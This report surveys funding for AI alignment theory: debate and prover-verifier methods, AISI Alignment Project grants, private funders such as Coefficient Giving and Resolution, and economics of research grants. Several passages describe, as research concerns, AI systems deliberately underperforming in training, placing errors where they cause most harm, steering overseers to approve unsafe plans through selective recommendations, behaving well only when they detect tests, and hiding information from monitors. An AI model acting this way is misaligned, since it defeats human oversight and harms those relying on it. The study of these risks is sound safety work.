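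Independent evidence is one way to make an argument stable. If a conclusion holds whenever two out of three independent tests are right, and each test is 99% reliable, the conclusion is 99.97% certain. Wrongly estimating each test's reliability at 98% lowers that certainty only to 99.88%. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to hold is much more fragile, because the same error cuts its probability from 37% to 13%.

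The theorem shows that, for stable arguments, the prover's claims are correct most of the time in equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy. The result improves on the original proposal, but it depends on several conditions that may not hold in practice.

The pieces of evidence have to be independent of each other. An AI system might cite three studies that all rely on the same faulty dataset, and a judge who counted them separately would be far too confident. UK AISI asked how to recognise independence in fields such as engineering and science, and whether debate could determine if evidence is independent.

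The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. AISI suspected that this was unavoidable in general. It invited researchers to prove this or find a counterexample, and to look for natural assumptions under which a much faster algorithm would work.

People have to judge the final claims well. The theory allows for occasional random mistakes, but human biases are often shared and consistent, so a prover could learn to steer every debate towards a question people usually get wrong.

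Training also has to reach the equilibrium. The theorem describes what good strategies look like, but it doesn't establish whether a particular training run will find them. A player might deliberately avoid giving its best answers during training, so that training never reinforces them.

Even if all these conditions hold, some errors remain. A system with a 99.9% success rate that makes a million decisions may get about 1,000 of them wrong. Random errors on that scale might be tolerable, but *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, an agenda for the institute's own research, warns that a sufficiently advanced system could choose to make its 1,000 errors where they would do the most damage. This is probably the most serious gap, because a better success rate reduces the number of errors without making the remaining ones random.

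The theorem also gives no guarantee for questions that have no stable argument, which probably include many that people would most like to ask. For these, AISI suggested aiming for honesty instead of correctness. Under its tentative definition, a system is honest if no small computation available to the players is much better than chance at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. An honest system could still be mistaken, but it would not be withholding knowledge that it could easily use.

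### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game pairs a powerful, untrusted prover with a weaker, trusted verifier. The verifier tries to solve problems with the prover's help without being fooled. For example, the prover can convince the verifier that 8,051 is not prime by giving the factors 83 and 97, which the verifier only has to multiply. A dishonest prover could not do this for a prime number.

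Whether this helps with alignment depends on how many important questions can be checked like the one about primes. Nobody knows of a comparable check for advice on economic policy. AISI asked which problems allow guarantees, how well those problems match the tasks people want AI systems to do, and how to train a good prover. It also asked for problems where a guarantee is provably impossible. Such proofs would be valuable because developers would know where not to rely on the method.

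### The awards

Public announcements describe 11 of the project's awards. The AI Security Institute chose three to show the range of its 60 grants. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four in Canada. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes one, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced another. The table sorts the 11 awards by field and by the kind of work their descriptions suggest.

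| Field | Project leaders | Subject | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and game theory | Bergemann and Morris | Rules, incentives and information for AI systems | Mainly theory |
| Economics and game theory | Smolin and Dworczak | Designing interactions between people and AI | Mainly theory |
| Economics and game theory | Jin | Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Mainly theory |
| Learning theory and statistics | Van Roy | A mathematical model of misalignment | Mainly theory |
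| Learning theory and statistics | Duchi, with Johari and Van Roy | Data needed to learn people's preferences | Mainly theory |
| Learning theory and statistics | Silverstein and Ganguli | Predictable training | Theory and experiments |
| Learning theory and statistics | Kong | Correcting bad behaviour by further training | Theory and experiments |
| Learning theory and statistics | Kahn | Physics data for testing theories of learning | Theory and experiments |
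| Probabilistic methods | Jiang | Estimating rare failures | Theory and experiments |
| Probabilistic methods | LawZero | Scientist AI | Theory and experiments |
| Testing AI models | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models that notice they are being tested | Mainly experiments |

Theory is the main part of five of these projects and a substantial part of five more. But the projects are not a random sample of the fund's awards, so they can't show what share of the fund went to theory. None is in cryptography or complexity theory, the two fields at the top of the agenda, but that is weak evidence that AISI funded little there, because even a random sample of 11 out of 60 awards would miss a field with five awards about a third of the time.

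The announcements date from around the start of the grants, so they give aims and methods rather than results.

### Scientist AI

LawZero's project is the closest in the sample to prover-verifier games. In its Scientist AI, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals of its own has less reason to deceive anyone. LawZero also wants the model to keep track of where information came from and how much to trust it. For example, the model might store "the manufacturer says this drug is safe" instead of "this drug is safe".

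The broader plan for Scientist AI, which AISI included in its agenda, is for the system to consider several explanations and estimate how likely each is. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the highest-scoring option, whereas a GFlowNet, the training method Bengio's group favours, is meant to choose each option in proportion to its score. If three explanations score 6, 3 and 1, a system trained to maximise the score always gives the first. An ideal GFlowNet gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so people could see that the first is far from certain.

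UK AISI listed two gaps in this plan. The first is that someone has to choose a language for the system's hypotheses, and the initial probabilities assigned to them have to be consistent with each other. The second is that it is hard to check how closely a trained GFlowNet matches the right proportions, because the ideal distribution is hard to sample from for comparison.

The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. This makes inspection easier but doesn't guarantee that the words mean what they seem to. In its agenda, AISI asks how much information AI systems could hide in innocent-looking text, and whether paraphrasing would remove it. Answers would strengthen the case for LawZero's design.

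### Incentives, information and memory

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply two branches of economics to AI: mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules under which people or machines act, and information design, the study of how to choose what each of them knows.

A standard result by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow shows that controlling information can influence even a perfectly rational decision-maker. Suppose an AI system wants its plans approved, and 30% of them are safe. Its overseer approves a plan only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. If the system revealed which plans were safe, the overseer would approve only those 30%. Instead, the system recommends all the safe plans and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Half of the recommended plans are safe, so the overseer approves all of them, which is 60% of the total. The overseer reasons perfectly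 and knows exactly how the system chooses what to recommend, but still approves an unsafe plan 30% of the time.

UK AISI asked whether overseers could get more information from such a system, for example by limiting the form of its messages. Bergemann and Morris plan to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design". Designers can make an AI system remember or forget, which an employer can't do with a worker.

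Forgetting could be useful in testing. Suppose a system can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests, and 99 of every 100 situations it meets are tests. If it loses 1 point for misbehaving in a test and gains 50 for misbehaving in real use, misbehaving lowers its expected score. A system that recognised the one real case would misbehave there. Economics can't settle the practical question of whether designers can keep a capable system from recognising tests.

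According to Brooks, Zhijing Jin aims for provable guarantees for several AI agents working together without supervision. Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak will study misalignment, robustness and trust between people and AI systems. Together with Bergemann and Morris's project, these awards suggest that AISI succeeded in drawing economists into the field.

### How training produces good or bad systems

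Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford has perhaps the most foundational aim in the sample. According to Stanford MS&E, he will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. With a good model, researchers could identify the conditions under which this happens and check whether real training methods meet them.

John Duchi leads a related project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The kind of data may matter more than the amount. Suppose 60% of people choose answer A over answer B. It could be that 60% always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60% of the time. Asking each person once can't distinguish the two cases, however many people take part, but asking twice can, because people would always repeat their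 answer in the first case and would do so only 52% of the time in the second.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, want to make the result of training more predictable. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Most methods behave like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which comes to rest in whichever valley it happens to reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball has no friction and never stops. It slows down where the loss is low, so it spends most of its time there. If it moves around thoroughly enough, a known formula gives the share of time it spends in each region.

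The project will test this method at a meaningful scale. It will also test whether a change to attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, makes training faster and more effective. The researchers then hope to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones. This last step is the hardest, because knowing that training will end in region A 80% of the time and region B 20% of the time helps only if someone can tell which region contains the aligned models.

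Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto studies learning by focusing on the data. Theories of learning often assume data far simpler than real text or images, whose exact structure nobody knows. Simulated data from high-energy physics is complicated, but researchers know how the simulation produced it, so they can check whether a model has learned the true underlying quantities or only something that predicts them.

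Linglong Kong will study whether developers can rely on further training to correct a system that starts to misbehave after release. Brooks notes that they may not be able to, in which case they would need more fundamental safeguards.

### Rare failures and models that notice tests

Bei Jiang's project addresses the agenda's problem of failures too rare to observe. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute to which Jiang and Kong belong, says that Jiang will use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. One well-known tool of this kind is importance sampling, in which testers sample more heavily where they expect failures and then adjust their estimate to correct for this. Suppose one prompt in a million is of a dangerous type, and the model fails on 2% of those. Testers who try 10,000 such prompts will see about 200 failures, and can calculate that this type causes about two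 failures per 100 million prompts overall. Testers who chose prompts at random would need hundreds of millions of them to find even a handful of these failures.

The method works only if testers know which prompts are dangerous. An AI system that was hiding its bad behaviour would have an incentive to fail on prompts the testers hadn't identified, so AISI was also interested in methods that don't rely on sampling.

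Any estimate from testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The ELLIS Institute will study this assumption with a grant that pays five researchers to work full time for two years. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping plan to measure how well models detect that they are being tested, train models to detect it, and look for ways to suppress the ability. They intend to release their tools and data openly.

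## How philanthropic funders pay for the same kind of work

After its first round of reviews, the Alignment Project had more good proposals than it could fund. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on social media that about 100 of the 800 or so applications were very promising. Funding them all would take another £13–17 million, and he asked private donors to help. The fund eventually paid for 60 projects.

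Private donors also fund alignment theory directly. They usually ask for less paperwork than ARIA or AISI, and many pay before the work starts.

### Small grants to individuals

Many independent researchers begin with the Long-Term Future Fund, which accepts applications from people without an employer. One of the fund's managers investigates each application and the others vote on it. Applicants propose a plan of work, such as spending a year on a question in decision theory, but don't have to promise a theorem by a certain date. Grants averaged about $55,000 per grantee in one of the fund's two reports for 2021 and $61,000 in the other.

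Suppose a donor pays a mathematician $60,000 in January for a year's work. The mathematician needs no savings or host institution. AISI pays monthly in arrears, so under its terms someone would have to cover at least the first month's $5,000, or $10,000 if AISI took another month to pay the claim. But paying upfront moves the risk to the donor, who may lose most of the money if the mathematician gives up in March.

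Manifund, a website for charitable projects, gives each of its "regrantors" a budget to spend on projects of their choice. Regrantors typically work in AI safety. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total. In the cycle from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. More than half of these were for less than $10,000, and the largest was for $200,000.

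Applicants to Manifund's scheme answer a few questions on a public page about the project's goals and budget, the team's track record, the most likely causes of failure and how much money they have raised in the past year. When Manifund introduced the scheme, it encouraged individual projects to apply because it could pay for them "in a pretty lightweight manner". Recipients later post progress updates on the same site. For example, Elizabeth Van Nostrand reported using a grant to extend work on chaos theory.

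The regrantors often publish their reasons too. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on acausal interactions, in which agents that have no way to communicate still influence one another's choices by predicting them. Larsen thought the team had some of the clearest thinkers on the subject, and several people Larsen trusted had recommended it. Two other regrantors brought the total to $80,000. It would probably have been hard for a proposal like this to meet AISI's actionability criterion, because it is unclear who could use the results.

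These published reasons also show that grants can depend on personal contacts. The $200,000 grant went to Forethought, which studies how society could manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. The regrantor, Neel Nanda, wrote, "I asked Forethought to apply." Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and disclosed working for an organisation that collaborates with Lightcone.

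Some schemes do not accept open applications. The research organisation FAR.AI runs one with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. On its page *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI explains that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the staff to assess anyone else. It plans to hold open calls later.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, combines the judgements of several recommenders. Its grants usually provide general support, and most go to charities or to groups hosted by charities.

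Each recommender reads the applications and estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do at each organisation. The donor decides how much to entrust to each recommender. A program then allocates the money in small steps, taking the recommenders in turn. At each step, it gives money to the organisation where that recommender thinks it would do the most good, taking into account what everyone has given so far.

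Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, give these scores to a theory group and a testing group:

| Slice of money | Theory group: Ada | Theory group: Ben | Testing group: Ada | Testing group: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Second $50,000 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Third $50,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

If a panel had $100,000 and averaged the scores, the testing group would get all of it, because its first two slices average 6.5 and 5.5 while the theory group's first slice averages 4. If the donor instead lets each recommender allocate $50,000, Ada's money goes to the theory group and Ben's to the testing group.

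The scores fall because an organisation spends its first money on its most valuable work. If Ada had $150,000 and Ben had nothing, the theory group would get the first $100,000. The remaining $50,000 would go to the testing group, because Ada values the testing group's first $50,000 at 4 and another $50,000 for theory at only 2.

Ada and Ben don't need to score on a common scale. If Ben multiplied all his scores by ten, his scores would dominate an average, but his own $50,000 would still go to the same place. This method suits unusual theory, which may impress only one expert.

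In practice the steps are much smaller. Recommenders also discuss the applications and revise their scores, and donors can adjust the final amounts. A round takes months, although the fund also makes faster "speculation grants". It publishes the recipients and amounts after each round.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving gave its grantmakers more freedom in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute, led by Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. By comparison, ARIA's theory call allowed six weeks between the deadline and the results, and AISI planned to take eight to ten weeks.

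Researchers can also answer a published call. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy put a star beside its favourite topics and a dagger beside those for which it would set a high bar. It acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators already knew and that the list would probably change. AISI was equally open about its own agenda, but it didn't mark any topics as ones to avoid.

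Coefficient Giving awarded $412,500 over two years to a team led by Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi to make AI agents safer and more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). That is roughly two-thirds of the average Alignment Project award of about $600,000.

The largest grants often begin with a conversation instead of a call for proposals. Coefficient Giving encourages organisations it trusts to propose bigger plans, including larger computing budgets and higher salaries. It is also looking for people to found new organisations, especially staff at the leading AI companies. Such applicants mainly promise to build a capable team and pursue a research plan, because the results are too far off to specify.

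### CORAL: one small group, five sources of money

Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consisted of Kosoy and Alex Appel when it asked for money on Manifund to hire a third researcher. In the request, Kosoy reported that the work had cost about $400,000 over the past year. The money came from these sources:

- ARIA
- a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures
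- the Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and draw a winner, who decides where the whole sum goes. Someone who puts $5,000 into a pot of $100,000 has a 5% chance of directing all of it. On average each donor directs as much as they put in, but only the winner has to spend time looking for a good use for the money.

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their money to Kosoy personally, not to the group. Kosoy didn't say how much each source gave. ARIA has supported this research through the TA1.1 project, now closed, and through an "opportunity seed", which ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists as active. Seeds have budgets of up to £500,000 and fall outside ARIA's programmes, so this one doesn't have to contribute to the common modelling language.

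Donors who are willing to pay individuals still can't employ them. A separate project, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, employed Appel and another of Kosoy's collaborators, Gergely Szucs. David Manheim managed the project under the sponsorship of AshGro, which hosts such projects.

Kosoy asked Manifund's donors to cover a salary, employment costs, administration and conference travel for about a year. The risks Kosoy listed included finding nobody suitable, hiring someone who wasn't skilled enough, and choosing a research direction that didn't work out. The request raised nothing, and nobody left a comment. The request was online by 26 April 2025, when an archived copy of Manifund's front page listed what appears to be the same project, so the $400,000 probably covers a year that ended in early 2025 or before.

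The donors' silence doesn't show that they had examined the plan and found it weak. CORAL was spending roughly $200,000 per researcher, so a third researcher could have taken almost a tenth of the $2.1 million that all Manifund's regrantors had for their 2025 cycle. Few of them could have paid for that alone. Kosoy had no way of knowing whether the problem was the price, the mathematics or that nobody had read the request. Most applicants to the Alignment Project also got no individual feedback, but AISI had at least assessed every proposal.

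CORAL's prospects later improved. Coefficient Giving is among the funders that Kosoy and Pathak thank in their October 2026 paper on robust bandits.

### Resolution: $160 million for one organisation

In June 2026, researchers from AISI and Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn, launched Sequent, an organisation they soon renamed Resolution. In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

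One of Resolution's founders is Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he was leaving the institute for family reasons, moving back to California and starting a nonprofit, but would continue to advise AISI. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him after the move, introduces him as Resolution's chief scientist. Another co-founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS (*Alex Holness-Tofts*).

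Some of the people who built the public fund had moved to a privately funded organisation. Their departures may be one reason AISI's second round did not open that summer as planned.

The founders had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. In its launch post, Resolution argued that theorists in separate small groups learn from each other too slowly. If they exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is only a few years away, they will have very few chances to build on one another's work. A large organisation could also afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their strongest models. Resolution doesn't think any one of its approaches is very likely to succeed, so it plans to pursue several and look for cases where one fills a gap in another.

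For example, researchers who study how neural networks learn might work out whether training reaches the safe equilibrium that the theory of debate describes.

Theoretical research used to need little funding beyond salaries. Resolution also plans to spend heavily on computing, because AI models can now do much of the mathematics and run experiments. It expects a proof to be a better check on an AI system's work than an experiment alone, although people will still have to decide which theorems are worth proving. It plans to pay well above the usual university and nonprofit rates, and wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch.

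Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on computing needs and successful hiring, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Donors can attach conditions too, but Resolution's concern the organisation's growth, whereas a milestone in an ARIA theory project might be the proof of a particular property. Resolution could in principle meet its conditions without proving anything. It could also not receive part of the money because it had hired too few people, even if it had proved an important theorem. This is sensible for a new organisation, since the donor can't know in advance how many good researchers will join or how much computing they will need. Neither the donor's announcement nor Resolution's gives the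 hiring targets, payment dates or reporting requirements.

Resolution has also recruited a team to continue MIRI's work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names the other members as Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski wrote in his *Understanding Trust project update* that grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and he asked donors on Manifund to fund 2027. His place at Resolution removes much of the uncertainty about his funding.

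Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda when it first gave MIRI a large grant in 2016. Ten years later, its successor's largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, supports some of the same researchers. Resolution gives its research directors substantial freedom over what to study and whom to hire, so the grant doesn't necessarily mean that the donor has changed its mind about the agenda.

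Smaller groups may lose people to Resolution, which acknowledged that experienced researchers are scarce and that it would be competing for them. It doesn't currently plan to train people who still need close supervision. To partly offset this, it will set aside a small part of the base grant for research elsewhere and for services the whole field uses. A theorist could then receive money from Coefficient Giving's donors that had passed through two organisations, each with its own view of what is worth funding.

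### How the amounts compare

The table converts pounds at $1.33, so its dollar figures for British programmes are approximate.

| Funding | Original amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one year's spending | $400,000 | $0.4 million |
| ARIA's theory call, first phase | £3.5 million | $4.7 million |
| The Alignment Project, 60 grants | £27 million | $36 million |
| Safeguarded AI, whole programme | £59 million | $78 million |
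| Resolution, base grant only | $108 million | $108 million |
| Resolution, full grant | $160 million | $160 million |

The full grant to Resolution is more than four times the Alignment Project's budget and exceeds the budgets of both British programmes combined. It is about 400 times what CORAL spent in a year, though it will last longer than a year. AISI's £120 million from the Treasury is worth about the same as the Resolution grant, but it has to cover much more than alignment.

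Coefficient Giving's total is larger still. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Only part of this money pays for theory. Transformer used a much narrower definition and counted about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

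Experimental groups have also grown with this funding. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is due to receive $68 million over three years.

These totals are a poor guide to what a particular theorist can get. The Alignment Project spread its money over many teams, and anyone with a suitable host could apply. A mathematician who wants to stay at a university in Toulouse may be more likely to get money from such a fund than from a much larger donor that prefers to build organisations in California.

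### Weaknesses and what defenders reply

The most obvious weakness of philanthropic funding is that it depends on a few donors. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so dozens of jobs could be at risk if it withdrew its support. CORAL had five sources of funding, but only one of them, ARIA, was a public body.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice the previous year's figure, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. This makes the money less dependent on one foundation, but it doesn't add much independent judgement, because the same staff advise many of those donors.

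A Coefficient Giving hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years. Most of this money is held up because only "a tiny number" of advisers can find and check good projects. More donors would help a neglected theorist only if some of them used different advisers or judged the mathematics for themselves.

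Resolution hopes to raise money from other sources later, and expects much more money to enter the field from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Its founders chose not to work inside an AI company partly so that they could speak out if they found alignment harder than the companies believed. Taking money that comes from the companies' success could make speaking out more awkward, although a donor who has left a company may not want to protect it. The Alignment Project faces the same problem more directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among its backers.

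Donors also change their priorities. Open Philanthropy warned applicants to its technical call that its priorities would probably change, and a researcher with a ten-year question can't plan around priorities that may be different next year. Coefficient Giving argues for funding quickly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire and expand, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. Public funding isn't necessarily steadier. ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition after two conversations, and AISI's expected second round hasn't opened.

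Berger said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the donors' early bets on AI safety had "aged really well". Semafor's example is Redwood, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and which OpenAI brought in to help analyse the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the website Hugging Face. That is good evidence for backing a new research group early, but Redwood's work is largely experimental, so it can't show whether the bets on theory were equally good.

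Some early grants are harder to judge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory. People who think OpenAI has made AI more dangerous will consider the grant a costly mistake, whatever influence it gave Open Philanthropy at the time.

The public also learns less about private grants than about public ones. AISI published its selection criteria, cost rules and answers to applicants' questions, and ARIA published its template grant agreement. Coefficient Giving and Resolution announced a far larger grant in two short posts. Manifund is an exception, since anyone can read its applications, its regrantors' reasons for making grants and its recipients' updates.

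Fewer reports leave researchers more time for research, and a grantmaker who knows a team well may not need monthly progress reports. Coefficient Giving also wants to save time by shortening its investigations, so that each grantmaker can handle more grants and applicants wait less. It still expects to turn down many good proposals. A typical grant needs approval from only two people, however, which leaves fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake, and outsiders have little information they could use to find one. Resolution plans to publish its research openly and quickly unless a result could also help someone do harm, so outsiders will at least be able to read that work.

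## What is known about milestones and open-ended money in research

An ARIA theory team promises a particular result by a set month, while Resolution's research directors can study more or less what they like. Economists have worked out when each arrangement should lead to better research and have tested some of their predictions on working scientists, though few of those scientists were mathematicians.

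### What economic theory predicts

A funder can count lemmas more easily than it can judge how close someone is to a good definition. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this matters when one person has several tasks. For example, tying a teacher's pay to test scores gives the teacher a reason to work harder, but also a reason to neglect what the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In their model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes for the same time. If people will do some work without extra rewards, a fixed wage can be best even when some of the work can be measured well.

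ARIA and AISI reimburse costs rather than paying for each theorem proved, so a researcher's salary works much like a fixed wage while the grant lasts. The pressure on researchers comes from reviews that can end the grant and from the need to win the next one.

Manso (2011) modelled this kind of pressure in *Motivating Innovation*. A person works for two periods and in each one chooses between a familiar method and a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better. The new method can be worth trying because the person can go back to the familiar one if it fails.

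Suppose a theorist can spend each year on a safe lemma, which has a 90% chance of success and is worth 1 point. Or the theorist can spend the first year on a risky reformulation of the whole problem. The reformulation has a 30% chance of working and earns no points itself, but if it works, the theorist proves a theorem worth 5 points in every later year. If it fails, the theorist goes back to lemmas. The table gives the expected points.

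| Terms of the grant | Lemmas only | Reformulation first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, no review | 1.8 | 2.13 |
| Two years, but the grant ends if the first year fails | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| Three years, no review | 2.7 | 4.26 |

The reformulation is the better plan unless there is a review, in which case the lemmas are better. The review also gives the theorist a personal reason to choose the lemmas, because the chance of a salary in the second year is 90% with a lemma and 30% with the reformulation. A third year makes the reformulation much more attractive because there is more time to use it.

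Manso concluded that the best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. It should pay more for failure followed by success than for the reverse. Tolerance alone is not enough, because early failure can also result from laziness. The threat of ending a contract discourages laziness but also pushes people towards familiar methods, so it can either help or harm exploration. Prompt feedback is essential in the model, because researchers need to know when to abandon a new approach. A quarterly review could therefore help by providing feedback, but could discourage exploration if researchers fear losing their funding.

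### Evidence from working scientists

The best-known test compares two American funders of biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, chooses scientists and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, mostly funds projects with aims set in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that HHMI scientists produced more papers that were highly cited, and more that hardly anyone cited, than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH money. The HHMI scientists were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

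One would expect that pattern from people taking more risks. But HHMI's awards are also larger and longer, and HHMI chooses the scientists itself, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from its tolerance of failure.

In a much larger study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined what happens to risky work when a grant comes up for renewal. Their data covered 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after allowing for differences between researchers, institutions and grants.

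| Sign of risk | Drop in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Results were extreme hits or flops | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work displaced earlier research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Researcher moved away from earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Work stood apart from the rest of the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Some penalty may be sensible, since a risky project can be a bad one. But among the grants the NIH renewed, other people's patents cited the riskier work more often, which suggests the penalty was too high. The penalty was also larger for new investigators. Novelty by itself was associated with a higher renewal rate, so the reviewers did not simply dislike new ideas.

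Discussion among reviewers may put novel proposals at a disadvantage. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, where individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After panel meetings, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4%. One remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets each panel member fund one proposal without the others' consent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar by giving each recommender a separate share of the money.

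Longer grants may change research less than their advocates hope. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the size and length chosen at random, and to name the two most important ways it would change their research. Longer grants made professors with tenure (a permanent post) more willing to take risks, but not those without it. Both groups put less weight on speed when the grant was longer.

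These effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% changed the chance of picking a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Answers about hypothetical grants may not match real behaviour, and only about 3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects how the winners work.

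The evidence on DARPA-style funding comes mostly from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that about half of the projects ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been chosen on review scores alone. ARPA-E's programme directors meet researchers every quarter, rewrite milestones and sometimes cancel projects. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to show that directors often changed timelines and budgets, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Goldstein and Kearney argue that this limits the risk across all the projects.

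In a separate study of how the agency picks projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to choose proposals that experts disagreed about, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Funders that can stop a project may be more willing to start an unusual one. Azoulay and Fuchs's group argue that the ARPA model moves exploration from the researcher to the programme director, who is free to fail. ARIA's Programme Director used that freedom to cancel the £18 million competition, but a mathematician who has to meet a milestone in month 6 does not have the same freedom.

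### From biology and engineering to mathematics

These results are hard to apply to alignment theory. Most of the studies measure success by citations or patents, which are weak evidence of whether a new definition of agency is right. The consequences of losing a grant also differ. A biologist may have to close a laboratory and lay people off. A mathematician with a permanent university post can keep working, but one without a post may lose their whole income.

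Many researchers in agent foundations have no permanent job. If Myers and Tham's result applies to them, a longer grant alone would not make them bolder. The survey included 703 people in engineering, mathematics and related fields. Myers and Tham also looked for groups that responded differently and found very few. But the engineering and mathematics group is too broad to reveal much about pure theorists.

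The third difference is how well researchers can describe progress in advance. Franzoni and Veugelers think that paying in stages works best for projects that can start small, run quick tests or set clear interim milestones. They consider these conditions rare in the natural sciences because much research needs expensive equipment. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so projects can start small, but whether they have clear interim milestones depends on the problem.

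Azoulay and colleagues believe the ARPA model suits only missions with measurable goals and sub-goals. They doubt it would suit an American programme to revolutionise the understanding of the brain, because nobody can measure that understanding. "Understand what an agent is" is a goal with the same problem. ARIA's theory strand was a better fit, because its aim was one product, a modelling language, and ARIA could list properties the language should have. The evidence from ARPA-E therefore supports ARIA's use of milestones in TA1.1 more than it would support using them for MIRI's original problems.

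### The case for milestones

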